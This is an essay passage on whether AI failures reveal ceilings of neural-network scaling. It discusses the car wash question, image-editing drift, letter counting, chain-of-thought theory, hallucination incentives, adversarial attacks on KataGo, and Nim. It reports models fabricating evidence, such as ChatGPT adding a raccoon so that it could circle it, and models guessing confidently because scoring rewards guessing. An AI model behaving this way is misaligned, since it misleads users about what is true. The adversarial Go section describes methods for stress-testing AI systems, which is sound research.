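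They also looked inside seven models whose parameters are public, and measured how strongly each favoured walking as they changed the distance. The distance shouldn't matter, because the car has to be at the car wash however far away it is. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh favoured driving throughout, but its preference for driving also grew with the distance. It got the question right because its initial bias towards walking was weaker. This supports Marcus's warning that one correct answer can come from many different mechanisms.

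The problem is worse on some kinds of questions than others. In a broader test by Li and colleagues, 14 models averaged 84.2% correct when a hidden requirement applied, but only 61.5% when something had to be physically present, as in the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found much lower scores on 1,145 requests that make no sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with photographs of banknotes. The best of their 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused to go along with it only 54.8% of the time. But the researchers deliberately kept requests that an AI model had failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would run into such failures in ordinary use.

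Wu and colleagues also found that the models could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it directly, without the misleading task. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but carried on with the task anyway in 44% of cases. This counts against the simplest version of Marcus's diagnosis, in which the knowledge is missing altogether. It fits better with a system that has a model of the world but doesn't reliably use it.

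People have already begun to retest the car wash question. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found that DeepSeek R1 failed it in April 2026 and passed in May, after an update. The company Mistral replaced its default model that same spring. The old model had answered correctly in two of its three modes, and the new one in none. These were single attempts, so luck may have played a part, but the Mistral result is the sort of backsliding Davis warned about. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

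### What fixed the failures

Alexander's 2022 post was subtitled *AI Size Solves Flubs*, but neither of his comparisons isolates size. The GPT-3 model he compared with GPT-2 was far bigger, but it was also InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The largest InstructGPT was no bigger than the original GPT-3, so extra training or luck, not size, explains why it corrected four of the original's six mistakes.

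The design of the image models also changed. In November 2024, when Davis first ran his 17 requests, ChatGPT passed them to DALL-E 3, a separate image model. By July 2025, OpenAI had built image generation into GPT-4o itself, so the same network processed the request and produced the picture. That partly fits Alexander's guess that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems, but not his expectation that size alone would be enough. ChatGPT Images 2.0 then added a reasoning stage. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that it can search the web and double-check its output, either of which might have helped with the horse.

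The clearest evidence of why models failed comes from testing the same model while changing only its setup. In the car wash tests by chorrocks, GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all failed with their reasoning mode off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official harness. Much of the apparent lack of ability was due to a lack of memory between moves. Astra with its reasoning effort set to none scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the standard harness.

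Changes of this kind can also cause failures. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question. With a short set of instructions about how to reason, the model gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of the much longer prompt of a working product, it was right in six of 20 trials with one version and none of 20 with another. Li and colleagues found that one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden requirement but did not help it tell when the requirement applied. Testing only the first kind of question would have made the problem seem fixed.

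On the earlier ARC puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* gives most prominence to "refinement loops", in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and repeatedly improves it using feedback on how well it works. Networks with only 7 million parameters and no general training beforehand also performed competitively. These results count against the view that only size matters.

Both sides can cite the remaining cases as support. Marcus, in *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, credits scaling "and some other tricks" for the better graphics of Google's 2025 image editor Nano Banana, but says that its trouble with parts and wholes has persisted. He has also said that AI needs symbols and a model of the world, so he could point to ARC Prize's observation that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing down the rules in its own shorthand. But he expected that researchers would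 have to build in the symbolic part, and Astra produced these descriptions itself. At least for small games with consistent rules, that is evidence against the claim that a neural network can't form a model of the world.

Measuring how much scaling contributed would require training several models that differed only in size and giving them all the same unpublished questions. Companies have little reason to do this with their best models, since a customer who wants an image of a horse on top of an astronaut doesn't care whether a bigger network or a second look at the prompt made it possible.

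## Image editing as a test case

Researchers can find out why a model failed more easily in image editing than in most other tasks. The original picture shows what should have stayed the same, and they can replace one stage of the process without changing the rest.

### How a model edits a picture

Qwen-Image-Edit, the model that moved the elephant, and other open models work roughly like this:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, reduces a picture of 512 × 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.
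2. Another network turns the written instruction into numbers.
3. The generator starts with random noise and removes it in a series of steps. At each step it uses the instruction and the compressed original to estimate what the finished picture should look like.
4. A decoder expands the result into pixels.
5. If there is a mask, which marks the area to change, software can put the original pixels back everywhere else.

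OpenAI and its competitors publish less about their image models, which may differ in the details.

Without step 5, the model redraws the whole image, including the face it was told to keep. The new face usually looks like the old one because training rewarded that, but the encoder loses some detail, and the generator replaces it with detail typical of its training pictures. This may be why the portrait in the earlier example came out more beautiful than the sitter.

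Developers can make the generator follow the instruction more strongly. According to *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a stronger setting makes the requested change more faithful but can also disturb more of the rest of the picture.

A mask avoids the problem with simple arithmetic. For each pixel, the software calculates

final = M × generated + (1 − M) × original,

where M is 1 inside the area to change and 0 outside it. Wherever M is 0, the original pixel survives whatever the generator drew. This works only if the software applies the mask to the pixels themselves. If it applies the mask to the compressed grid, decoding can still alter the rest slightly.

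Editing an image also requires choosing which area to change. Users once drew masks by hand, but ASCII.jp's *最新の画像生成AIは“編集”がすごい！* (2026) explains that recent editors select the region automatically. They can select the wrong region, and even a careful outline of an elephant will leave its shadow behind when the elephant is removed, unless the outline includes the shadow.

### Why small changes add up

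Each new edit usually starts from the last output, so the model's earlier mistakes become part of the picture it edits. Small changes of equal size partly cancel out if their directions are random, so 25 of them would add up to about five times the size of one (√25), compared with 25 times if they all went in the same direction.

*Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to the second case. Over several edits, parts of the picture that were meant to stay the same drifted towards the textures and style that the generator tends to produce. Each picture could look realistic, so someone who compared it only with the previous one might not notice the change.

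Some of the damage happens even without an edit, because encoding and decoding a picture doesn't return exactly the same picture (*Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, 2026). *Déjà-VAE* (2026) measured this by encoding and decoding 179 images 25 times without editing them. Between the fifth round and the last, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 12.48 decibels on a standard measure of how closely a copy matches the original, equivalent to a roughly 18-fold increase in squared error. An improved encoder and decoder, which needed no extra training, cut the loss to 0.57 decibels, equivalent to an increase in squared error of about 14%.

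But when the researchers put the generator back in, the pictures still drifted substantially, even if they stayed compressed between edits. So better compression removes only one of the two causes of drift.

Training can reduce the drift that remains. *ACEdit* (2026) tested chains of ten edits, because most published tests stop after three to five, which is too few for much drift to build up. An AI judge scored each final picture from 1 to 5 on how well the model had avoided unrequested changes. The base model scored 3.03 and the improved one 3.85. The researchers also checked that the models had made the requested edits, since a model that left the picture untouched would also avoid unrequested changes.

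### Four versions of one model on the same test

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best record of progress. Its test, RISEBench++, contains 1,000 cases in which the model must work out what the edited picture should show. In one chain of instructions, the model has to set a clock forward an hour, turn the whole clock upside down, and then turn the minute hand through 3,600 degrees, which brings the hand back to where it started.

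Two Google models judged whether each result followed the instruction, preserved the rest of the picture and looked plausible. A case counts as correct only if it gets full marks for all three. Yang and colleagues tested 58 editing systems, including OpenAI's image models from April 2025 to September 2026:

| Type of task | GPT-Image-1 (April 2025) | GPT-Image-1.5 | GPT-Image-2 (April 2026) | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (September 2026) |
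|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal: show the scene earlier or later | 51.0% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| Causal: show what an action would do | 49.0% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 69.0% |
| Spatial: change positions or viewpoint | 29.5% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Logical: solve a puzzle or continue a pattern | 5.5% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 27.0% |
| Counterfactual: break a familiar rule, or fix something impossible | 41.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |
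| Hybrid: three to five edits in a row | 7.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| All tasks | 31.8% | 40.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |

Sunburst had the highest overall score of any system, and OpenAI's models improved about fivefold on the two types of task where they had scored lowest. But Sunburst still failed 73% of the logical tasks. It got 32.5% right when the task included the rule and only 18.2% when it had to infer the rule from the picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is almost a year older, did better on the logical tasks, getting 36.0% right.

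Yang and colleagues conclude that understanding the instruction is now a bigger problem than producing a good-looking picture. Their judges were better at assessing whether an edit followed the instruction than how good the picture was. On a sample of 200 edited pictures, the judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.84 for following instructions, 0.61 for preserving the rest of the picture and 0.41 for plausibility, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many people would also fail some of the tasks, such as predicting a chemical reaction, so not all of the failures are on simple tasks.

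Other tests use different pictures and scoring, so their results can't extend this series, but they reveal other weaknesses. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) tested precise changes to charts, slides, web pages and vector graphics. GPT-Image-2 came first with 47.1, less than half the maximum, while the best open model scored 21.9. GPT-Image-2 was good at recolouring vector graphics but bad at changing how rounded a web page's corners were, which someone with the page's source code could do by editing a number.

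In *MIEScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) had people rate the results of 3,000 requests to combine two or more pictures. GPT-Image-2 was the best of 12 models at following the instructions and preserving what it should. The models had particular trouble replacing text without changing its lettering. The raters saw the pictures at only 512 × 512 pixels, so they probably missed many small changes.

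Photo restoration is a stricter test, because the user wants the original back. In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) tried 12 wordings of the request on 35 damaged images. Six wordings asked the model to stay faithful to the original and six didn't. Asking for faithfulness reduced severe changes, such as invented flames, from 12 cases to three. The wording that produced the best-looking pictures, according to automatic measures, also produced the least accurate ones. Someone who has only the damaged photograph can't easily tell whether an attractive restoration is accurate.

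### OpenAI's claims for Images 2.5

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claims that the model is better at "editing only what you've asked for", follows instructions more reliably over several edits, and builds on earlier edits without degrading the picture. It illustrates these claims with videos and a customer's praise. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeats that editing is more consistent, but its figures measure how often the model produces harmful images.

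In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, a journalist who tried the model before its release was impressed. The journalist used it to restyle a photograph of a cat and design a friend's tattoo, and found it much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets recognisable. This was an informal trial of a few requests, and the results still sometimes looked AI-generated.

RISEBench++ provides stronger evidence, but it supports OpenAI's claims for only one of the two versions the company sells to developers. Sunburst, the slower and more precise version, beat GPT-Image-2 by almost nine points overall and had the highest score of any model for preserving the rest of the picture. Flare, which OpenAI recommends for most uses, scored 46.0%, slightly below GPT-Image-2's 47.8%, though with 1,000 cases a gap that small could be due to chance. On chains of edits, Flare scored 20%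 and GPT-Image-2 scored 21%. Flare may still be better at simple requests, which this test doesn't cover. Results on chains of five edits also don't show whether quality holds up over 20.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, four weeks after Yang and colleagues published their results. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI again claims better consistency over successive edits.

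### The raccoon that wasn't there

*Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of several image models on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. Willison asked them for a crowded scene in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books, with a raccoon holding a ham radio hidden in it. He couldn't find the raccoon in some of the pictures. A Hacker News user called rizaco gave ChatGPT one of these and asked it to draw a red circle around the raccoon. ChatGPT added a raccoon with a ham radio to the scene and drew the circle around it.

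A child who couldn't find the raccoon would probably say so. ChatGPT's mistake seems to come partly from how these models edit images. It had to produce a new picture, and one with a circled raccoon fits the request better than one with a circle around nothing. It also didn't question whether there was a raccoon to circle.

Willison had earlier asked Claude to find the raccoon in a picture made by an older model. Claude, which was only reading the picture, concluded from an instruction card in the corner that there was a raccoon, but it couldn't definitely spot the animal.

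If ordinary software had drawn the circle on top of the original picture, the edit couldn't have added a raccoon as false evidence. But the model would still have had to tell the software where to draw, and since its misunderstanding would have remained, it might have circled the wrong thing.

### Protecting the rest of the picture

Agent Banana, the system Ye and colleagues built, gives the image model only a small part of the picture at a time. A language model, the planner, breaks the request into small edits. A second agent, the executor, finds the object to change, cuts out a patch around it at full resolution, has the image model edit the patch, and blends the result back into the original. It then checks the edit and tries again if necessary. To undo an edit, the system retrieves the earlier picture instead of having a model redraw it.

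Ye and colleagues tested Agent Banana on 96 sessions, each with three instructions and a picture of about 12 million pixels. Agent Banana scored 0.84 on background similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.72. But Agent Banana followed instructions less well, scoring 0.849 to Nano Banana Pro's 0.911.

The background measure defines the background as the pixels that changed least, so it might exclude a large unwanted change, such as a moved elephant. A separate check on whether other objects stayed the same should catch such changes, but Agent Banana led on that check by only 0.871 to 0.861. Together, these results are good evidence that the system preserves fine detail but weak evidence that it prevents bigger mistakes.

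It also needs a capable planner. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with a smaller language model, the smaller model often produced commands that the tools couldn't read.

### Which errors point to a ceiling?

An unwanted change can come from the way the model generates pictures or from a failure to understand the request, and surrounding software can remove some errors of both kinds. Yang and colleagues helped to separate these causes with a system of their own, called RISE-Agent. They kept the same image generator throughout and added help one part at a time:

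| System | Logical tasks | Spatial tasks | Hybrid tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator alone | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| With a planner | 14.0% | 48.0% | 13.0% | 40.5% |
| With a planner and tools | 32.0% | 37.5% | 12.0% | 42.6% |
| With a planner, tools and a checker | 39.0% | 37.5% | 28.0% | 48.0% |

The planner, GPT-5.1, worked out what the finished picture should show and described it to the generator. This alone more than tripled the overall score. The generator could already make many of these edits, but it hadn't worked out what to draw.

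The tools include a Sudoku solver and programs that draw lines or recolour part of a picture. They helped a lot with logical tasks but worsened results on spatial ones, perhaps because drawing programs don't suit photographs. The last improvement may be partly an artefact, since the checker was also one of the two models that graded the test.

Errors caused by generation do reveal a limit, but a narrow one. As long as the encoder discards detail and the generator redraws everything, even a huge model can't guarantee an exact copy of the areas outside the edit without a mask, though it can get closer. *SR-Edit* (2026) added a self-correction method to Qwen-Image-Edit and raised the similarity of those areas to the original from 0.87 to 0.94, without weakening the requested changes. The elephant is therefore good evidence about what this design can guarantee, but almost no evidence about how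 well AI can understand a request.

Errors of understanding matter more for Marcus's argument, because perfect copying wouldn't fix them. The image generator alone scored 0.5% on logical tasks, but help from GPT-5.1 raised the score to 14% before the system had any tools. GPT-5.1 is also a neural network and already had, at least in part, an ability the generator lacked, so the generator's low score doesn't show that neural networks can't do these tasks. Inferring a rule from a picture is a better candidate for a lasting limit, since the highest score on those tasks was 31.2% and RISE-Agent, even with all its extra parts, scored 26.0%. Still, the score of OpenAI's best model on them has risen from 2.6% to 18.2% since April 2025.

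If surrounding software removes an error, the error was a limit of one component, though not necessarily of the whole method. Marcus could fairly cite the jump from 14% to 32% on logical tasks, because a Sudoku solver is the sort of symbolic program he recommends. Across all tasks, however, the planner added almost 28 percentage points and the tools added two.

Companies are now building this kind of help into their products. Mint's *Meta's latest AI model can generate images, websites and even QR codes* reports that Meta's Muse Image can search the web, run code and refine its own pictures. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that developers using Images 2.6 can mark where a change should go and set how much the model plans before it draws. If one of these products leaves the elephant where it was, an outsider won't know whether the generator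 improved or a program pasted the elephant back.

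## Which failures last, and how to tell

Image generators lose detail partly because they receive a compressed version of the picture. Language models have a similar problem with spelling. In 2024 most of them miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three.

### Letters the model never sees

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, known as tokens, and replaces each chunk with a number. Whole words would be the natural choice of chunk, but *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) points out that there are too many of them, especially once you count every form of every verb in every language. The tokenizer therefore chooses chunks largely by how often they occur. It might split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) prints the first chunk as "str", which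 would give the word a fourth r.)

The model receives three numbers and no letters. To answer correctly, it must have learned during training that "raw" contains one r and "berry" contains two, and it must add these counts. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a mistake about any one chunk makes the total wrong, even if the model can count perfectly. A network with as many layers as GPT-4 should be able to count to ten, so counting probably isn't the obstacle.

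Language models miscount letters in many words besides "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words, and the model often failed. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested several models on similar questions about 500 random words. They scored no higher than on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and sometimes lower.

Yet the problem had an easy workaround. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) suggests asking the model to list the word's letters in order, and then asking how many r's are in the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then answered three. When the letters are on separate lines, each is its own chunk. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got the answer without this help, though it took about 22 seconds. Writing out steps didn't always work, because GPT-4 could still get the letters of a chunk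 wrong.

Children can count the r's in a word because they can see them. Models failed at this because of the way developers represent text, so the failure is very weak evidence about how well a model can reason.

### What a transformer can't do in one pass

Researchers have proved that some failures are unavoidable under certain conditions. A transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all the tokens at once. If it has to answer immediately, it therefore gets the same number of successive steps for a long question as for a short one.

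The parity of a row of 0s and 1s is whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. A person can find the parity by going along the row and switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1. This is easy, but longer rows take more steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per stored number can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and without an enormous number of gates. Parity isn't one of them, so no amount of training will let such a transformer solve it in one pass for rows of every length.

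The limit disappears if the model can write down its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it gets one more step per word. The same paper proves that with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Parity needs only a few gates per digit, so the number of written steps only has to grow in proportion to the length of the row. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on problems that are hard to do all at once, especially for networks with few layers.

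The model does need enough steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer gains little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about 20 steps for a million tokens. If certain conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved are true, such a transformer still couldn't always tell whether there is a route between two places on a map of one-way streets. It becomes considerably more powerful if the number of steps is proportional to the input's length.

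These theorems apply to inputs that can grow without limit while the network's depth stays fixed. Real inputs have a maximum length, so a deep enough network might handle every row of digits it gets in practice. The limits on one-pass answers also don't apply to a model that can write and run a program. But the proof that written steps are enough shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find them, and a model with plenty of room to write out its steps can still make an early mistake.

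Someone who said in 2020 that a transformer couldn't reliably follow a long chain of reasoning in a single pass was therefore right, and had mathematical support. But developers got round the limit without replacing transformers, by letting them write more.

### Why models keep guessing

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which people call hallucination. A court once fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such statements have an ordinary statistical origin and persist because of how developers grade their models.

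The statistical part concerns facts that follow no pattern. If a model has seen almost nothing about somebody's birthday, it cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A wrong date looks just as plausible in a sentence, so a model trained to produce plausible sentences will sometimes write one. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a good predictor of text should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

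The theorem is more limited than that title suggests. As *Innovation* (2026) sets out, the theorem assumes that the model produces statements without being asked a question, and that a "fact" is any statement that could occur in the kind of document the model learned from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors. The theorem doesn't rule out a product that looks up birthdays or responds "I don't know" when it can't provide one.

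Current tests discourage models from answering "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. One guesses at the other 30 and gets 6 right, while the other answers "I don't know" to all 30. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the guessing model wins by 76 to 70, even though it gave 24 wrong answers. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guessing model loses by 52 to 70.

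More generally, if a wrong answer loses c points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. Guessing is worthwhile only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of nine points, only above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to change their scoring in this way. They don't think adding more hallucination tests would be enough, because developers would still train their models to do well on the tests that dominate the rankings.

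Three of the four named researchers work at OpenAI, which would prefer its models' falsehoods to be a problem of incentives. The honest model in the example can also identify the 30 questions it can't answer, and Rabanser and colleagues' results showed that we can't take that ability for granted. Still, while companies reward guessing, we can't learn much about the method's limits from their models' guesses. If falsehoods stayed just as common after companies had penalized wrong guesses for several years, that would be much better evidence of a limit.

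### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines many possible continuations.

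Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

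The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo evaluates a large ring-shaped group of stones as safe when it is in danger. The same attack works on other leading Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help. Beginners can easily learn to defend against it.

One might expect such a specific fault to be easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The search column shows how many positions the defender examined per move, and 64 is already enough for KataGo to be superhuman:

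| Defence | Search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

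Defenders almost always beat the attacks they had trained on, and the attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But new attackers kept succeeding, mostly with slightly different rings. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, while the programs seem to have learned particular examples rather than the general idea. Marcus made the same criticism of GPT-3, using the example of the dead cow.

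KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges groups of stones by a local rule that breaks down when the groups get large. The vision transformer's defeat counts against this, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself gets little practice against unusual strategies.

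The contest is partly unfair because KataGo has to play thousands of games against the same opponent, and its network doesn't change between them. A human champion would remember the earlier games and would probably become suspicious after losing the same way a few times. The newest version tested is from May 2024, so the results can't show whether KataGo still has the fault.

The Go programs show that a system can be much better than people at a task and still have a weakness that a beginner could correct. This supports the view that reliability lags behind skill. It also counts against predicting a low ceiling from a gross mistake, since anyone who had only seen KataGo lose its rings of stones would have badly underestimated how well it plays.

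### A children's game that self-play didn't learn

Nim is a much simpler game. On each turn, a player removes as many counters as they like from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Mathematicians have known how to play Nim perfectly since 1901. The method is to write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the eights and ones columns are odd, and removing the whole heap of nine makes every column even. Playing Nim well therefore requires working out the parity of each column.

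Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built a program in the style of AlphaZero and had it learn Nim by playing against itself. Their work drew new attention in March 2026, when Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced its publication in the journal *Machine Learning*. They measured how often the program's network could tell a winning position from a losing one:

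| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

More search didn't reliably help. In one position with five heaps, the network put 97.4% of its probability on a losing move, and the program still hadn't found the winning move after four million simulated continuations, about a thousand times the number of positions in the whole game.

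To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored its results for each position separately. On five heaps, the table chose the best move about twice as often as the network did. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that parity was the cause, but neither is conclusive. The table was no better than the network at judging who was winning, and the altered game is easier in every way, since the best move is always to take one counter.

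The network was also small, and Zhou and Riis say they haven't ruled out that this kind of program could master Nim. Their experiment suggests that self-play is a poor way to discover parity, but it doesn't show how a network thousands of times larger would do.

Riis has found a way round the problem. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* shows that a network does better if it also sees the position before the last move. If all the columns were even in that position, the network only has to look at the one heap that changed to work out how to make them even again. This doesn't work for every such game. Kong, Ram and Yu found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that showing the network earlier positions wasn't enough for Chomp, a relative of Nim in which players take bites out of a rectangular bar. Training it on known best moves did produce perfect play on a 10 × 11 board and nearly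 perfect play on a 9 × 10 one, but that requires someone to have solved the game already.

None of this limits AI as a whole. The rule for perfect play in Nim takes a few lines of code, so a language model that can write a short program can play perfectly by using one instead.

### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone offers a way to separate failures like letter counting from failures like KataGo's. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when we test it. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" makes an error of performance, but usually knows the right form of the verb.

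In psychology experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected it to fall. So when babies drop their favourite toys, the reason may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

The same kind of check can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, named Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

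Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers made the classifiers look through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made people see a dog at a brief glance.
- Give people the machine's limits. Classifiers call certain abstract patterns a "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until you learn that they must choose a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
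- Adapt the task to each of them. People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then suddenly can't. Machines seemed to get worse gradually, but they showed the same sudden drop when researchers chose the pieces to suit machines.

One failure survived these checks. Nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone concluded that those networks really did lack something. He did not extend this conclusion to all neural networks, noting that a different design could learn such judgments, though inefficiently.

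Letter counting looks like a failure of performance, because models did much better once they were given the individual letters. The car wash failure is partly one too, since models could often supply the missing fact when asked for it directly. That explanation doesn't fit KataGo's failure, because the program had the whole board position, plenty of time to search, and training on examples of the attack.

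Under Firestone's approach, a model's defenders can't excuse a mistake by saying that the model knew the answer unless they find conditions under which it gets the answer right. A customer who wants to book a flight may reasonably not care about an ability that appears only in a carefully designed experiment. Whether the model lacks an ability or only fails to show it matters more for forecasts, because developers can often change the conditions more easily than they can create a new ability.

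We should also avoid judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Many people got the car wash question wrong too.

### Four signs of a ceiling

A failure is more informative about a method's ceiling, and so has a likelihood ratio further from 1, if it has these features:

1. It survives large increases in scale.
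2. It comes back on fresh examples.
3. We understand its cause, and more training wouldn't remove it.
4. The known workarounds don't get rid of it.

Here is how letter counting looked in 2024, next to the fault in Go:

| | Letter counting | Rings in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Survives scale | Yes, GPT-4o still made many mistakes | Largely, though more search makes attacks harder |
| Comes back on fresh examples | Yes, on thousands of words | Yes, with newly trained attackers |
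| Cause | Known: the model doesn't see letters | Uncertain: probably self-play |
| Survives workarounds | No, listing the letters usually works | Yes, after three kinds of defence |

The cause of the letter-counting failure and its workaround were better guides to how deep the problem was than tests on bigger models and new words. The tokenizer hides the letters, which explains why a bigger network might not help and why spelling the word out does. Someone who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was deep, because much bigger models still got word after word wrong.

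The case for a real limit is stronger in Go, mainly because people tried hard to fix the fault and failed. But the limit is on how well these programs resist an opponent who has studied them, and it hasn't stopped them from becoming superhuman. We also don't know which part of the method causes the fault. Tseng and colleagues suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, or letting it keep learning while others attack it. If either approach held up against newly trained attackers, that would show that the fault comes from self-play or from freezing the network, not from neural networks in general.

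## What the invention of the aircraft shows

When a flying machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903, onlookers had to decide whether the fault lay in that design or in the whole idea of a flying machine. Several eminent men had already rejected the idea. People arguing about AI usually quote these men only briefly, but the original texts are more useful because they give the men's reasons, which were mistaken in different ways.

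### Newcomb's squares and cubes

In September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his time, claimed in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force". He declined to say that people would never fly, knowing that anyone who said so would hear about philosophers who had called things impossible that others went on to do.

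His main argument was about size. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area, but it has eight times the volume and therefore eight times the weight. Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) reprints a second article, mostly from *The Independent* of October 1903, in which an inventor makes a flyer that fits in a watch case and can carry a button. Suppose it weighs half as much as the button. This is what happens when the inventor builds larger copies, with all weights in buttons:

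| Size | Weight of the machine | Weight the wings support at the original speed | Left for cargo | Speed needed for cargo to grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
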